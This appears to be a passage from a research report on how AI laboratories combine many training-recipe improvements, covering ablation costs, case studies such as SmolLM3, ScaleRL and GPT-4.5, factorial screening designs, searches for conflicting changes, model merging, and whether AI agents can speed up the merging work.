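| Masking between documents | Stops tokens from drawing on unrelated documents in the same training sample | Faster and more stable training on long texts |
| No weight decay on embeddings | Stops shrinking the table that turns tokens into numbers | More stable training, same performance |

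The team tested these changes on a model of the final size, but trained it on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11 trillion used in the main run. The last change came from another open model, OLMo 2, so it is a small example of a finding that transferred successfully from one model to another.

Tests for the absence of harm can easily miss small harms. If four changes each raised the loss by 0.2%, most single comparisons would not show it. Together they would raise the loss by about 0.8%, which equals about a 15% difference in compute by Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb.

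Changes to the training data compete more directly, because a larger share for one kind of text leaves less for the others. Hugging Face tried a published recommendation to make code 25% of the training text, and scores on English tests fell. With 10% code, the model did no better on those tests than with none. The team kept 10% code anyway because it wanted a model that could program.

In Hugging Face's experience, a team can confidently reject a change that makes results worse in a small test, but needs longer tests before trusting one that improves them. A team that follows this advice would wrongly reject changes that hurt in small tests but help at larger scale.

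### What SmolLM3's tests cost

Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations while developing SmolLM3. The table gives its computing budget in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

| Work | GPU-hours | Compared with the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 | 100% |
| Ablations for the main stage of training | 69,120 | 25% |
| Ablations for the stage after it | 46,080 | 17% |
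| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 17% |

Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58% as much as the main run. The true figure may be higher, because the budget includes 15 days of ablations for the main stage but the playbook's text gives 20 days, which would add about 23,000 GPU-hours.

A test with 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of the main run. The team also used a smaller setup, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half, or less than 300 GPU-hours. A team can therefore run about seven small tests in the GPU time needed for one test at the final model size.

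### The fault that the small tests missed

SmolLM3's first problems came from parts of the recipe that nobody had thought of as changes. Training slowed within hours of launch, partly because the full 24-terabyte dataset had outgrown the storage system. The program that fed data to the model also slowed training, because it built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the main run had about 100 times as many steps as a short test.

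The team replaced this program with one from an earlier project, which restored the speed but made the loss noisier. The replacement read long documents in order, so one poor file could fill an entire batch. The team shuffled the data again and relaunched.

A more serious fault appeared after about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling smoothly, but the model scored worse on standard tests than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point. SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and an older data mixture, so the new model should have scored higher.

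The team suspected the way it had split the model between processors. SmolLM2 fitted on one processor, but SmolLM3 needed two, and the code had used the same random seed on both. This correlated the starting parameters in the two halves and made the model learn less efficiently. To test its suspicion, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The team fixed the fault within a day of noticing the poor scores, but had to start the main run again.

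The 3-billion-parameter ablations had the same fault but did not expose it, because an ablation measures the difference between two runs, and a fault that harms both equally cancels out. Only the comparison with SmolLM2 revealed it. Since the fault was part of the baseline, it could also have changed which modifications looked useful, although Hugging Face reports no case of this.

After the repair, the team trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with SmolLM2's architecture and data and one with SmolLM3's. The SmolLM3 version was better. This comparison tested all the changes together at equal model size, but it cannot show how much of the separate gains remained once they were combined.

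The earlier ablations also left the team with few possible causes to check, because it had already tested nearly everything else that differed between the two models. If it had changed the architecture, data and code together without testing them, it might have blamed a harmless change and removed it.

The team continued to integrate findings during the main run. After about 7 trillion tokens, it branched off short runs of 50 billion tokens to test new datasets. For example, one mixture contained 60% new mathematics data and 40% of the existing mixture. These tests measured the new data's effect on a model that already had everything else in the recipe. A later stage of training on reasoning made the model worse at long texts, and the team fixed this by averaging the model's parameters with those of an earlier version.

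### ScaleRL's four stages

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published example of the procedure. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a recipe called ScaleRL. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts at each.

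They wanted to know how good a model would eventually become, as well as how quickly it improved. They therefore fitted this curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. As C grows, C_mid/C approaches zero and the pass rate approaches its ceiling, A. When C equals C_mid, the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of its eventual gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point. C_mid and B therefore describe efficiency, while A describes final performance.

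A recipe with a low ceiling can still do better in a short test. The table uses the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted to three versions of ScaleRL. The larger batch has 2,048 answers per update instead of 768, and the longer limit lets the model write about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000.

| Version | Ceiling | Share of gain after 4,000 GPU-hours | After 16,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
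| Standard | 0.610 | 70% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Larger batch | 0.645 | 15% | 66% | 98% |
| Longer limit | 0.645 | 12% | 66% | 98% |

A team that compared pass rates after 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard version, although both of the others end up better. The team could predict this before the run ends by fitting the curve, if it had enough data from the run.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the shape of the curve. Researchers usually fit a power law to the main stage of training. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually answer everything correctly. Their own curve predicted 0.645, close to where the run was levelling off.

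The first screening comparison was between ways to coordinate the processors that generate answers with those that update the model. In PipelineRL, the first group keeps generating answers while the second sends it new parameters. PipelineRL reached a performance ceiling similar to the older method's, but much faster, so it became part of the new baseline.

Khatri and colleagues then tested six more design choices separately, using about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each run. They could not make the runs much longer because the baseline became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours, with too many of its answers reaching the length limit.

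Two of the choices had large effects. The first, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The processors that generate answers and those that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision reduces this mismatch. The second was CISPO, a formula for turning scored answers into updates, which had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's formula.

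Smaller gains came from leaving out questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and from dropping questions once the model had answered them correctly at least 90% of the time. The choice of how to scale the rewards made little difference.

ScaleRL combines the best option from each comparison. Its ceiling was 0.61, the same as with the precision fix alone. The other changes had also raised the ceiling in separate tests, but combining them with the precision fix did not measurably raise it further. The comparison is imprecise because the earlier ceilings came from much shorter runs, but it suggests that the changes were largely redundant.

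**Leave-one-out tests.** Khatri and colleagues then returned one choice at a time to its old setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. They did this for at least seven choices, which would take at least 112,000 GPU-hours, more than their longest run. Every version had a ceiling within 0.02 of the others. Three repeats of ScaleRL itself had varied by almost as much, so no single choice had a clear effect on the ceiling in these tests.

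This is the redundant pattern from the invented examples at the start. The precision fix and CISPO each raised the ceiling when added, but removing either one barely lowered it. Khatri and colleagues note that the precision fix helps formulas like DAPO's by reducing numerical instability. CISPO may make the model less sensitive to the same problem. A team could therefore probably drop either change without lowering the ceiling much, but dropping both might lower it more.

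The choices still affected efficiency. To compare them, Khatri and colleagues refitted the curves with the same average ceiling for every version. ScaleRL had a slope B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for the version with DAPO's formula. If both had the same midpoint, ScaleRL would need about 14% less compute than the other version to reach 90% of its eventual gain. But Khatri and colleagues found it hard to put an error margin on B, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain.

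The changes may also complement each other in keeping training stable. The baseline stayed stable for about 6,000 GPU-hours with the precision fix alone and about 7,000 with CISPO alone, while the combined recipe stayed stable for at least 16,000.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and the larger batch, so the recipe still changed somewhat after the leave-one-out tests. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run. The recipe also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Scout outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

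Khatri and colleagues kept the parts that had looked redundant, arguing that a part can make little difference in one model and matter in another. They tested this by removing the precision fix, which hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model but made Scout worse. This is good evidence for keeping the precision fix, but it doesn't show that every other redundant part is worth keeping.

### De-risking runs at larger laboratories

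The largest laboratories publish much less about how they combine changes. OpenAI researchers described some of their work on GPT-4.5 in a recorded discussion. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the discussion, reports that preparations began about a year before the main run. The preparations included de-risking runs, which are large trial runs that check a combined recipe before the main run.

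*Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted article based on the same discussion, reports that OpenAI started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one by one, checking that each benefit persisted as the runs grew. Six to nine months before the final run, OpenAI did another large run to test whether the model design and the computing system worked well together.

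If this description is right, OpenAI's de-risking runs resembled the chain of new baselines that Hugging Face recommends, except that OpenAI tested the chain at several scales. It had a strong reason to do so, since one of the project's surprises, according to Deciphr AI, was how differently its components scaled.

The de-risking runs left some questions open. A team member quoted in the notes said that OpenAI almost always starts a large run "with a lot of unresolved issues", because waiting to resolve them all would delay it too long. The team also made changes during training, and some helped more than expected.

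One fault in the GPT-4.5 run resembled SmolLM3's. Several problems with different symptoms all came from a rare error in a basic function that adds numbers in PyTorch, the software library OpenAI was using. When the team voted on the likely cause, this explanation got the fewest votes. When a merged recipe fails, the cause may therefore lie outside the new changes.

Such experiments can account for a large share of development costs. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's training run used less. It bases this on a projection that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These totals also include work on other models, so they do not measure the cost of integration.

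Technical reports show what changed between recipes, but often not what each change contributed. Hugging Face lists the main settings of several open-weight models. Kimi K2 kept DeepSeek-V3's attention design and position encoding but changed many other settings.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32 billion |
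| Optimizer | AdamW | MuonClip, a variant of Muon |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several steps, then a smooth decline | Constant, then a decline |
| Steps to reach the full learning rate | 2,000 | 500 |
| Tokens per batch | 12.6 million, rising to 62.9 million | 67 million |

Moonshot ran some of its ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion were active per token. Kimi K2 has 64 times as many active parameters. Such small tests can compare optimizers or schedules with little compute, but they can miss a problem that appears only in the full model. Comparing the two finished models is not an ablation either, because they differ in too many ways.

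DeepSeek seems to have changed fewer of these settings in its previous step, from DeepSeek-V2 to V3. It kept the same attention design, position encoding, optimizer and number of warm-up steps while nearly tripling the total parameters. Keeping familiar parts reduces the number of possible causes if a larger run goes wrong.

Reports on reinforcement learning have a similar gap. Khatri and colleagues point out that the reports for Kimi k1.5 and Mistral's Magistral describe their recipes in detail but include few experiments showing why their choices are better than the alternatives.

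### Changing many things at once

A laboratory can also rely on its researchers' judgement and put many changes into one run without first testing each one. Hugging Face advises against this because if the model improves, the team won't know why. That matters less to a team that only wants a better model.

The best argument for bundling is that small gains take too many runs to measure separately. Suppose that ten changes each lower the loss by 0.005, and that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, about what Thomas found. For one gain to be twice its standard error, a team would need 32 runs with the change and 32 without it. Testing all ten changes separately against the same 32 baseline runs would take 352 runs in total. If the gains add up, the ten changes together lower the loss by 0.05, which a team could see fairly clearly from two runs, one with all ten changes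 and one with none.

Bundling also measures the joint effect directly, so it can reveal changes that help only together. It saves time too, because the tests in a chain must run one after another. Each of ScaleRL's 16,000-processor-hour runs used 80 processors, so it would have taken just over eight days. Ten such tests in a row would take nearly three months.

But a bundle can lower the loss overall even when one of its changes is harmful. If one of the ten changes raised the loss by 0.02 instead of lowering it, the bundle would still lower the loss by 0.025. The team would probably keep all ten, even though removing the harmful one would nearly double the improvement. That change would then become part of the next baseline, and other teams might copy it.

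When a bundle of changes fails, the team has to find the cause. If one of eight changes is responsible, the team can find it in three rounds by testing four changes, then two of the remaining suspects, then one. This search can fail if the problem comes from a conflict between two changes, because both halves may work when each contains only one of them. Noise makes the search harder still, since one misleading result makes the team search the wrong half.

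Judgement works best when researchers have seen similar changes before and can recognize a failure quickly. It is less reliable when a problem is new, as the vote on the GPT-4.5 fault showed. Changes made during a run are especially hard to judge, because the team usually has no second full-size model that continued with the old settings for comparison. The short branches Hugging Face used for new data provide such a comparison with a small fraction of the compute.

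In practice, teams combine the two approaches. Dean explained that Google periodically bundles changes that have passed separate tests. ScaleRL's developers also tested changes separately first, but added most of them in one step. They then did leave-one-out runs to check for parts that had stopped helping, because a good overall result could have hidden them.

### What complexity costs

Every extra change has to be tested, and the test can use more compute than the change saves. A change that makes training 0.6% faster, the average for the autoresearch agent's 20 changes, would have saved about 1,650 GPU-hours in SmolLM3's main run. Testing it once on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens would have taken about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the result would almost certainly have been too noisy to show the gain. The change could still save more compute than the test used if the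 run were much larger or if many later models kept it.

Every part added to a recipe also creates more possible interactions. Eight new parts form 28 pairs, and a ninth adds eight more. Most pairs will cause no trouble, but the team has more to check whenever a run goes wrong or another part of the recipe changes. When Hugging Face moved from SmolLM2 to a larger model, it had to validate the whole recipe again.

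Parts with sensitive settings take extra work to tune, because other changes can shift their best values. DAPO's formula has a limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, and Khatri and colleagues found that this limit affected the ceiling itself. CISPO has a similar limit, but doubling it from 4 to 8 made no significant difference. A team might reasonably choose CISPO even if a well-tuned version of DAPO's formula did equally well, because CISPO is less likely to need retuning after the next change.

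Another formula, GSPO, performed almost as well as CISPO in the short tests and was easy to tune. But several longer runs with GSPO suddenly got worse. Restarting from an earlier point fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter models but not for Scout. The small difference in average performance would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two formulas.

Adding code also creates more places for faults. Hugging Face's replacement data program, for example, solved one problem but introduced another. The playbook defends quick fixes near a deadline but warns that too many leave a patchwork that is hard to maintain or improve. It also recommends testing library upgrades and two-line edits, since these can affect results as much as a deliberate change to the recipe.

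### Who decides what goes in

The tests leave some decisions to judgement. Hugging Face's rule allows a change to do some harm in exchange for another benefit, but somebody has to decide how much. For ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues generally chose the option with the higher ceiling and used efficiency to decide between options with similar ceilings. A laboratory with a small budget might sensibly put efficiency first, because its runs would end long before they approached the ceiling.

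The purpose of a model can rule out changes before anyone tests them. Hugging Face wanted SmolLM3 to run on phones and had about three months to develop it, so it decided against a mixture of experts, which needs more memory for the same amount of computation. The many published gains from mixtures of experts were therefore of no use to this recipe.

A small team can make these decisions easily because the people who run the tests also choose the recipe. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could probably now handle the main training stage of a model like Llama 3, with a few more for work such as adding languages or images. It recommends giving small teams plenty of compute and having them train a new model every two or three months.

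GPT-4.5 needed hundreds of people. According to Hamamoto, OpenAI's machine learning and systems teams worked together until they had defined exactly which model to train. Neither team could judge a change alone, because one that made the model learn better might run badly on the available hardware. Large groups also face the problem Shazeer described at Google, where every researcher wants his own inventions in the model. The people who choose the recipe must be willing to leave out a colleague's improvement even when it works.

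## Whether merging can be done in parallel, and by AI agents

Suppose 20 teams each bring a laboratory one change that beat the current baseline. Their measurements are all correct, but once the laboratory merges the first change, the other 19 gains were measured against a baseline it no longer uses. How much the laboratory benefits from having so many teams depends largely on whether it has to work through the remaining changes one by one.

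### The case that merging is serial

If a lab adds changes one at a time, as Hugging Face recommends, it can't test the third change until it has decided whether to keep the second.

Testing every combination in advance would remove the waiting, but 20 changes form 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, including 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. With five-minute runs like those of the autoresearch agent, one processor would take about 16 hours to test all the pairs and ten years to test all the combinations. Ten thousand processors could test all the combinations in about nine hours, but only for a model small enough to train in five minutes.

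The full-size de-risking run adds a further delay. It tests the whole recipe, so it can't start until the laboratory has decided what to include in it, and hiring more researchers doesn't shorten the run.

A simple model shows what this does to the pace of research. Let D be the total work of finding k changes, N the number of researchers, M the time needed to merge one change and V the length of the full-size check. One cycle then takes:

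T = D/N + kM + V

The table uses illustrative numbers. Each of 20 changes takes ten researcher-months to find and three days (0.1 months) to merge, and the full-size check takes a month.

| Researchers | Finding changes | Merging | Full-size check | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 months | 2 months | 1 month | 13 months | – |
| 200 | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 4 months | 3.3× |
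| 2,000 | 3 days | 2 months | 1 month | 3.1 months | 4.2× |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 4.3× |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The first tenfold increase in researchers more than triples the speed, and all further increases together add only about a third more.

The laboratory could instead use its extra researchers to find more changes. At three days per merge, it can merge ten changes a month, as many as 100 researchers would find. With 1,000 researchers, it would have 100 candidates a month and could merge only the best ten. If true gains are normally distributed with mean zero, and tests identify the best changes without error, those ten would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 researchers, the best ten of 1,000 would average 2.67. Ten times as many researchers would therefore raise the total gain by about half without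 faster merging.

### Testing the whole queue at once

A laboratory with enough processors can avoid much of the waiting in a chain of tests. Some software teams test each code change in a queue on the assumption that every change ahead of it will pass, and a laboratory could do the same. With 20 changes, it would start 20 runs at once, the first with change 1, the second with changes 1 and 2, and the last with all 20. If change 7 is harmful, the first six results still count, and the laboratory only has to restart runs 8 to 20 without change 7.

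The number of rounds then depends mostly on how many changes fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the laboratory needs 2.9 rounds on average instead of 20. If half of them fail, which is one reading of Shazeer's estimate for Google, it needs 10.5. Testing this way takes more computation, about 39 runs in the first case and 115 in the second, instead of 20. In the model above, the two months of merging would shrink to about nine days in the first case and one month in the second.

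This method makes the same decisions as the slow chain, so it hides redundancy in the same way. It also needs a clear result from every comparison, so if the gains are about as small as run-to-run noise, each of the 20 runs would have to be repeated several times.

### Designs that test many changes in every run

Statisticians use factorial designs to learn more from each run. Each run switches on a different selection of the changes, chosen so that every change is on in half of the runs. The main effect of a change is the average result of the runs with it minus the average result of the runs without it. Each of the other changes is on in half of both groups, so their main effects cancel out.

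Every run therefore provides evidence about every change. With N runs and a run-to-run standard deviation of s, the standard error of each main effect is 2s/√N, however many changes the design includes. In the earlier example of ten small gains, testing them separately took 352 runs, while a factorial design needs only 64 for the same precision. All 64 can run at the same time.

A full factorial design tests every combination of changes, while a fractional one tests a chosen subset. Plackett-Burman designs, published in 1946, need especially few runs. A 24-run version can screen up to 23 changes, which is enough for all 20. For each change, it compares the 12 runs that include it with the 12 that don't. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 252 runs, 12 for each change and 12 for the baseline.

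A main effect differs from both an add-one-in effect and a leave-one-out effect because the other changes are on half of the time. For two changes, it is the average of those two effects. The table applies this to the four invented cases from the start, with a and b again equally good.

| Case | Gain from adding a alone | Loss from removing a | Main effect of a | Joint gain of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
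| Independent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Redundant | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Complementary | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Conflicting | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The two main effects add up to the joint gain in every row. This also holds for larger bundles if changes interact only in pairs. Main effects are therefore a better way to predict the gain of a whole bundle than separate tests against the old baseline.

But the laboratory can't decide from main effects which changes to keep. The main effects are identical in the first three rows, although dropping b would lose little of the gain if the changes were redundant and most of it if they were complementary. In the last row, both main effects are positive, so the laboratory would keep both changes and gain 2, although either one alone would have gained 3.

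With so few runs, an interaction between two changes also distorts the measured main effects of unrelated changes. In the 24-run design, the pattern of runs in which two changes are both on or both off partly matches the on-off pattern of several other changes. An interaction of size I between the two shifts the measured main effects of those other changes by I/6, up or down. If two changes each lower the loss by 0.03 but fix the same weakness, so that together they also lower it by only 0.03, some of the other changes will look 0.005 better or worse than they are, which could hide a small real gain or make a useless change look helpful.

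Researchers usually assume that few interactions are large. A laboratory that doubts this can repeat the 24 runs with every switch reversed, which stops interactions between pairs from distorting the main effects. Measuring every pairwise interaction would take at least 211 runs, because the laboratory would have to estimate 190 interactions, 20 main effects and one overall average.

**Practical limits.** Someone must first write code that can switch all 20 changes on and off in any combination, so part of the merging happens before the first test. Two changes that replace the same part, such as two new optimizers, can't both be on. If two changes together make training break down, they spoil six of the 24 runs, which weakens the estimates for all 20 changes. The runs also usually share the same learning rate and other settings, which will suit some combinations better than others.

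### A screen of five training settings

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) applies a fractional factorial design to a real training loop derived from autoresearch. The study covers settings within one recipe rather than discoveries by separate teams, but it shows both what a designed screen can find and how it can mislead.

The five settings were the number of layers, the ratio of width to depth, the learning rate for Muon, the batch size, and the share of the run over which the learning rate declines. Each had a low and a high value, which makes 32 combinations. The design used 16 of them, one for each combination of the first four settings, with the fifth set by a rule based on those four. A main effect can then be confused only with an interaction among four settings, which is usually small.

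The table gives the effect of each high value on the loss, measured in bits per byte of held-out text. A positive number means the high value was worse. The two-minute results come from one run of each combination, and the others come from five runs of each.

| Setting | Low → high | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 262,144 → 524,288 | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
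| Layers | 6 → 8 | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Width-to-depth ratio | 48 → 72 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 → 0.05 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Final decline | 25% → 50% of the run | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

The two-minute screen correctly showed that a small batch and fewer layers mattered most in short runs. It also showed apparent harm from a longer decline, but that effect was indistinguishable from zero in the repeated runs, so a team that trusted the screen might have ruled out the longer decline without good reason.

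A main effect can be misleading, as it was for the width ratio. In follow-up runs with the batch size fixed, Chavarro Polania also estimated interactions. The ten-minute estimates imply that the wider setting alone lowered the loss by about 0.003, two extra layers alone raised it by 0.004, and both together raised it by 0.011. Averaged over both depths, the wider setting looked slightly harmful, but it helped the six-layer models that did best. These runs all used the same random seed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

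Part of this interaction may come from how the code defines the settings. The code sets the width by multiplying the number of layers by the ratio and rounding up to a multiple of 128. Going from six layers to eight leaves the width at 384 with the low ratio but raises it from 512 to 640 with the high ratio, so adding two layers is a larger change with the high ratio. Two teams could create the same kind of interaction if each changed a setting that the other's code uses to calculate something else.

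The study also compared the screen with a greedy search, which keeps any change that improves the current best recipe, and with random choice. With ten-minute runs, the best recipe from the 16-run screen scored 1.0907, and the best from 20 greedy runs scored 1.0903. The best scores from five batches of 16 random picks averaged 1.0906. These gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe, so the three methods did about equally well. But the greedy runs had to be done one after another, which takes 200 minutes, while the 16 runs of a screen or a random batch could finish in ten minutes on 16 processors.

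This is encouraging for parallel search, although the random result is weak evidence about larger problems. Sixteen random picks from 32 combinations cover about 40% of them, but with 20 changes they would cover less than 0.002%. Chavarro Polania recommends the screen because, although all five of the best random recipes had the small batch and six layers, only the designed comparison showed that these two settings were responsible.

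In longer runs of an hour, the best recipe from the screen fell behind both the greedy winner and a recipe with eight layers and a medium width, which scored 0.975 against 0.984. The eight-layer model also had 50 million parameters instead of 40 million, so extra capacity may explain its lead.

The ranking changed again on another machine with a different model of graphics processor. Of the four recipes tested there, the eight-layer recipe stayed first, but the screen's best recipe came last, and one chosen as a poor control rose from last to second. This may be partly because a faster processor completes more training steps in the same time. Laboratories that pool results from time-limited tests on different machines could therefore mistake a difference in hardware for a difference between recipes.

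### Finding what broke a bundle

A laboratory can also merge every change at once and look for a cause only if the combination fails. If a single change is responsible, repeatedly halving the list of candidates finds it in about log2(n) runs, where n is the number of changes. For 20 changes, five runs are enough.

Those five runs can be done at the same time. The laboratory can number the changes from 1 to 20 in binary, which takes five digits, and assign one run to each digit. Each run includes the changes that have a 1 in that run's digit. If change 13 (01101 in binary) causes the failure, the second, third and fifth runs fail and the other two succeed, so writing 1 for each failure and 0 for each success gives the number of the change.

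A conflicting pair of changes is harder to find, because testing each half of the changes separately misses the conflict when the two land in different halves. If 20 changes are split at random into two groups of ten, this happens 53% of the time.

The laboratory can still find the pair by adding changes in a fixed order. It first searches for the shortest list starting from change 1 that fails. The last change on that list is one of the pair. It then keeps that change switched on and searches the earlier ones for its partner in the same way. Each search takes at most five runs, so the laboratory needs at most ten. No method that gets only a pass or a fail from each run can guarantee fewer than eight, because seven runs can distinguish at most 128 possibilities and there are 190 possible pairs.

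The runs in this search must be done one after another, since each depends on the last. With runs as long as ScaleRL's, the search would take nearly three months. Testing all 190 pairs at once would take eight days but use about three million GPU-hours. Extra processors can therefore shorten the work, but the GPU-hours needed rise quickly with the size of the model.

Both searches depend on each bundle either clearly working or clearly failing. A crash is a clear failure, but most shortfalls are not. If each comparison gives the right answer 90% of the time, five in a row are all correct only 59% of the time, and ten only 35%. A laboratory looking for a change that raises its loss by a few hundredths has to repeat its runs or use a factorial design instead.

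### Merging models instead of recipes

Laboratories can avoid some of this work by merging trained models. Several teams each train a copy of the same base model in a different specialty, such as mathematics or programming. The laboratory then merges the resulting models, so no team has to wait for another's training recipe.

One way to combine the specialists is to average their parameters. If training moves the base model by d₁ for the first specialist and d₂ for the second, the average is the base model moved by (d₁ + d₂)/2. As a simplification, suppose that the two moves are perpendicular and equally long, and that the loss on each task rises with the square of the distance from that task's specialist. The averaged model's squared distance from each specialist is then half the base model's, so each task keeps half of its gain. With six such specialists, each task keeps a sixth.

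Adding the moves in full, d₁ + d₂, can do better or worse than averaging them. If neither move affects the other's task, the merged model keeps both gains completely. But if each task is equally sensitive to movement in every direction, the second move harms the first task as much as the first move helped it, and no gain remains. The improvements still interact, but through the parameters rather than the training recipe. Averaging also fails for models that started from different random parameters, because they may store the same ability in different places.

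Averaging can also repair interference, as when Hugging Face restored SmolLM3's ability to handle long texts.

The other main way is distillation, in which a single student model learns from the specialists' answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025, DeepSeek trained specialists in areas including mathematics, programming and agent tasks from one base model, then trained the final model on their answers. DeepSeek reported that the student was slightly behind the specialists in their own areas and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. The interference was therefore small, but removing it took another round of joint training.

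Neither method can merge most of the changes that laboratories find for the main stage of training. A better optimizer or learning-rate schedule lets training use less compute, and nobody can extract that saving from the finished model's parameters or answers. A new architecture may not have matching parameters to average. Specialist models let teams work on different capabilities in parallel, but a laboratory still has to merge training recipes to make the base model more efficient.

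### AI agents as integrators

To merge one change, someone has to move the code into the shared recipe, retune the settings and investigate failures, and also wait for test runs, which take a fixed time. AI agents can do much of the labour. If the three days per change in the model above consist of one day of work and two of training, agents that did the work instantly would cut the two months of merging to 40 days. Agents could save more time if they predicted results well enough to need fewer runs.

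Lin, Wang and colleagues tested such predictions in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). GPT-6 Sol received records of past experiments and estimated how much a proposed change would improve a given recipe. Reinforcement learning with these estimates as the reward trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to make better proposals. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code for the proposals that the researchers chose to test.

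The researchers calculated that a typical training process would need results for 25,600 proposals. Getting them all from real runs, at 45 GPU-hours each, would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. With their system, they used 200 real runs and spent about $40,000 on runs and predictions.

They tested the trained model on recipes it had not seen, with four real training runs for each situation. On ordinary language models, which predict text one token after another, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by an average of 0.007, and giving GPT-6 Sol 300 past results as examples did not help. The small model's proposals made things worse on average before training, and 39% of them still did harm afterwards.

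For merging, the predictor matters more than the proposals. Given two proposals for the same recipe, it picked the better one between 61% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar accuracy in predicting conflicts would shorten the search for them only modestly. Suppose one of 190 pairs conflicts, and a predictor ranks it above a randomly chosen harmless pair 65% of the time. A laboratory that tested pairs in the predicted order would find the conflict after about 67 tests on average, compared with 95 in random order. Lin and colleagues did not test predictions of interactions, and these may well be less accurate.

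The predictor also needed fresh results. During training, the researchers tested proposals it had rated highly and added the results to its records. When the records stayed fixed instead, the predictor's accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. For instance, it overrated a harmful change to nanochat's optimizer, and that change's share of the proposals for nanochat then rose from 30% to 79%. With updated records, the change's real result was added early and its share fell to 8%.

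Merging would probably make records go out of date even faster. In this experiment, every proposal modified the same fixed reference recipe, so only the proposals changed over time. When a laboratory accepts changes, the recipe changes too, and an old record may describe a gain that another change has since made redundant. Because the reference was fixed, the experiment also did not test how proposals combine. Combining 20 good proposals from this system would pose the same problem as combining 20 good changes from separate teams.

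The results suggest that when several agents pool their findings, they should add the results most likely to correct their current mistakes, and that a large collection of miscellaneous results can be less useful. Three versions of the system each used 200 real runs and differed only in how the researchers chose the second hundred. The average gain was 0.017 when they tested the proposals that the predictor rated highest, 0.015 when they drew the extra experiments at random from the original collection, and 0.011 when they tested random proposals from the model during training.

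Agents would also have to look for interactions without being told to. Prime Intellect's agents, for example, rarely tried removing parts from the speedrun recipe. Factorial designs and searches for conflicting pairs are mechanical enough for an agent to run today, so better instructions may help as much as greater ability.

### What laboratories report about their own pace

If merging were a severe bottleneck, a laboratory could automate much of its research without speeding up overall. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar situation, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development even though AI has begun to automate some components with people still involved. According to Decrypt (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code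 changes.

That doesn't show that merging was the cause. If writing code took 20% of each research cycle, an AI that made it instantaneous would make the cycle only 1.25 times as fast. The other 80% could be merging, but it could also be waiting for processors, reviewing code, running experiments or deciding what to try. New improvements may also have become harder to find, so that a faster process produced the same rate of progress.

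Google's own statements also appear to conflict. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. The statements could both be true if AI's help made up for research getting harder, or if that help became more useful after the October report.

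According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November report found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

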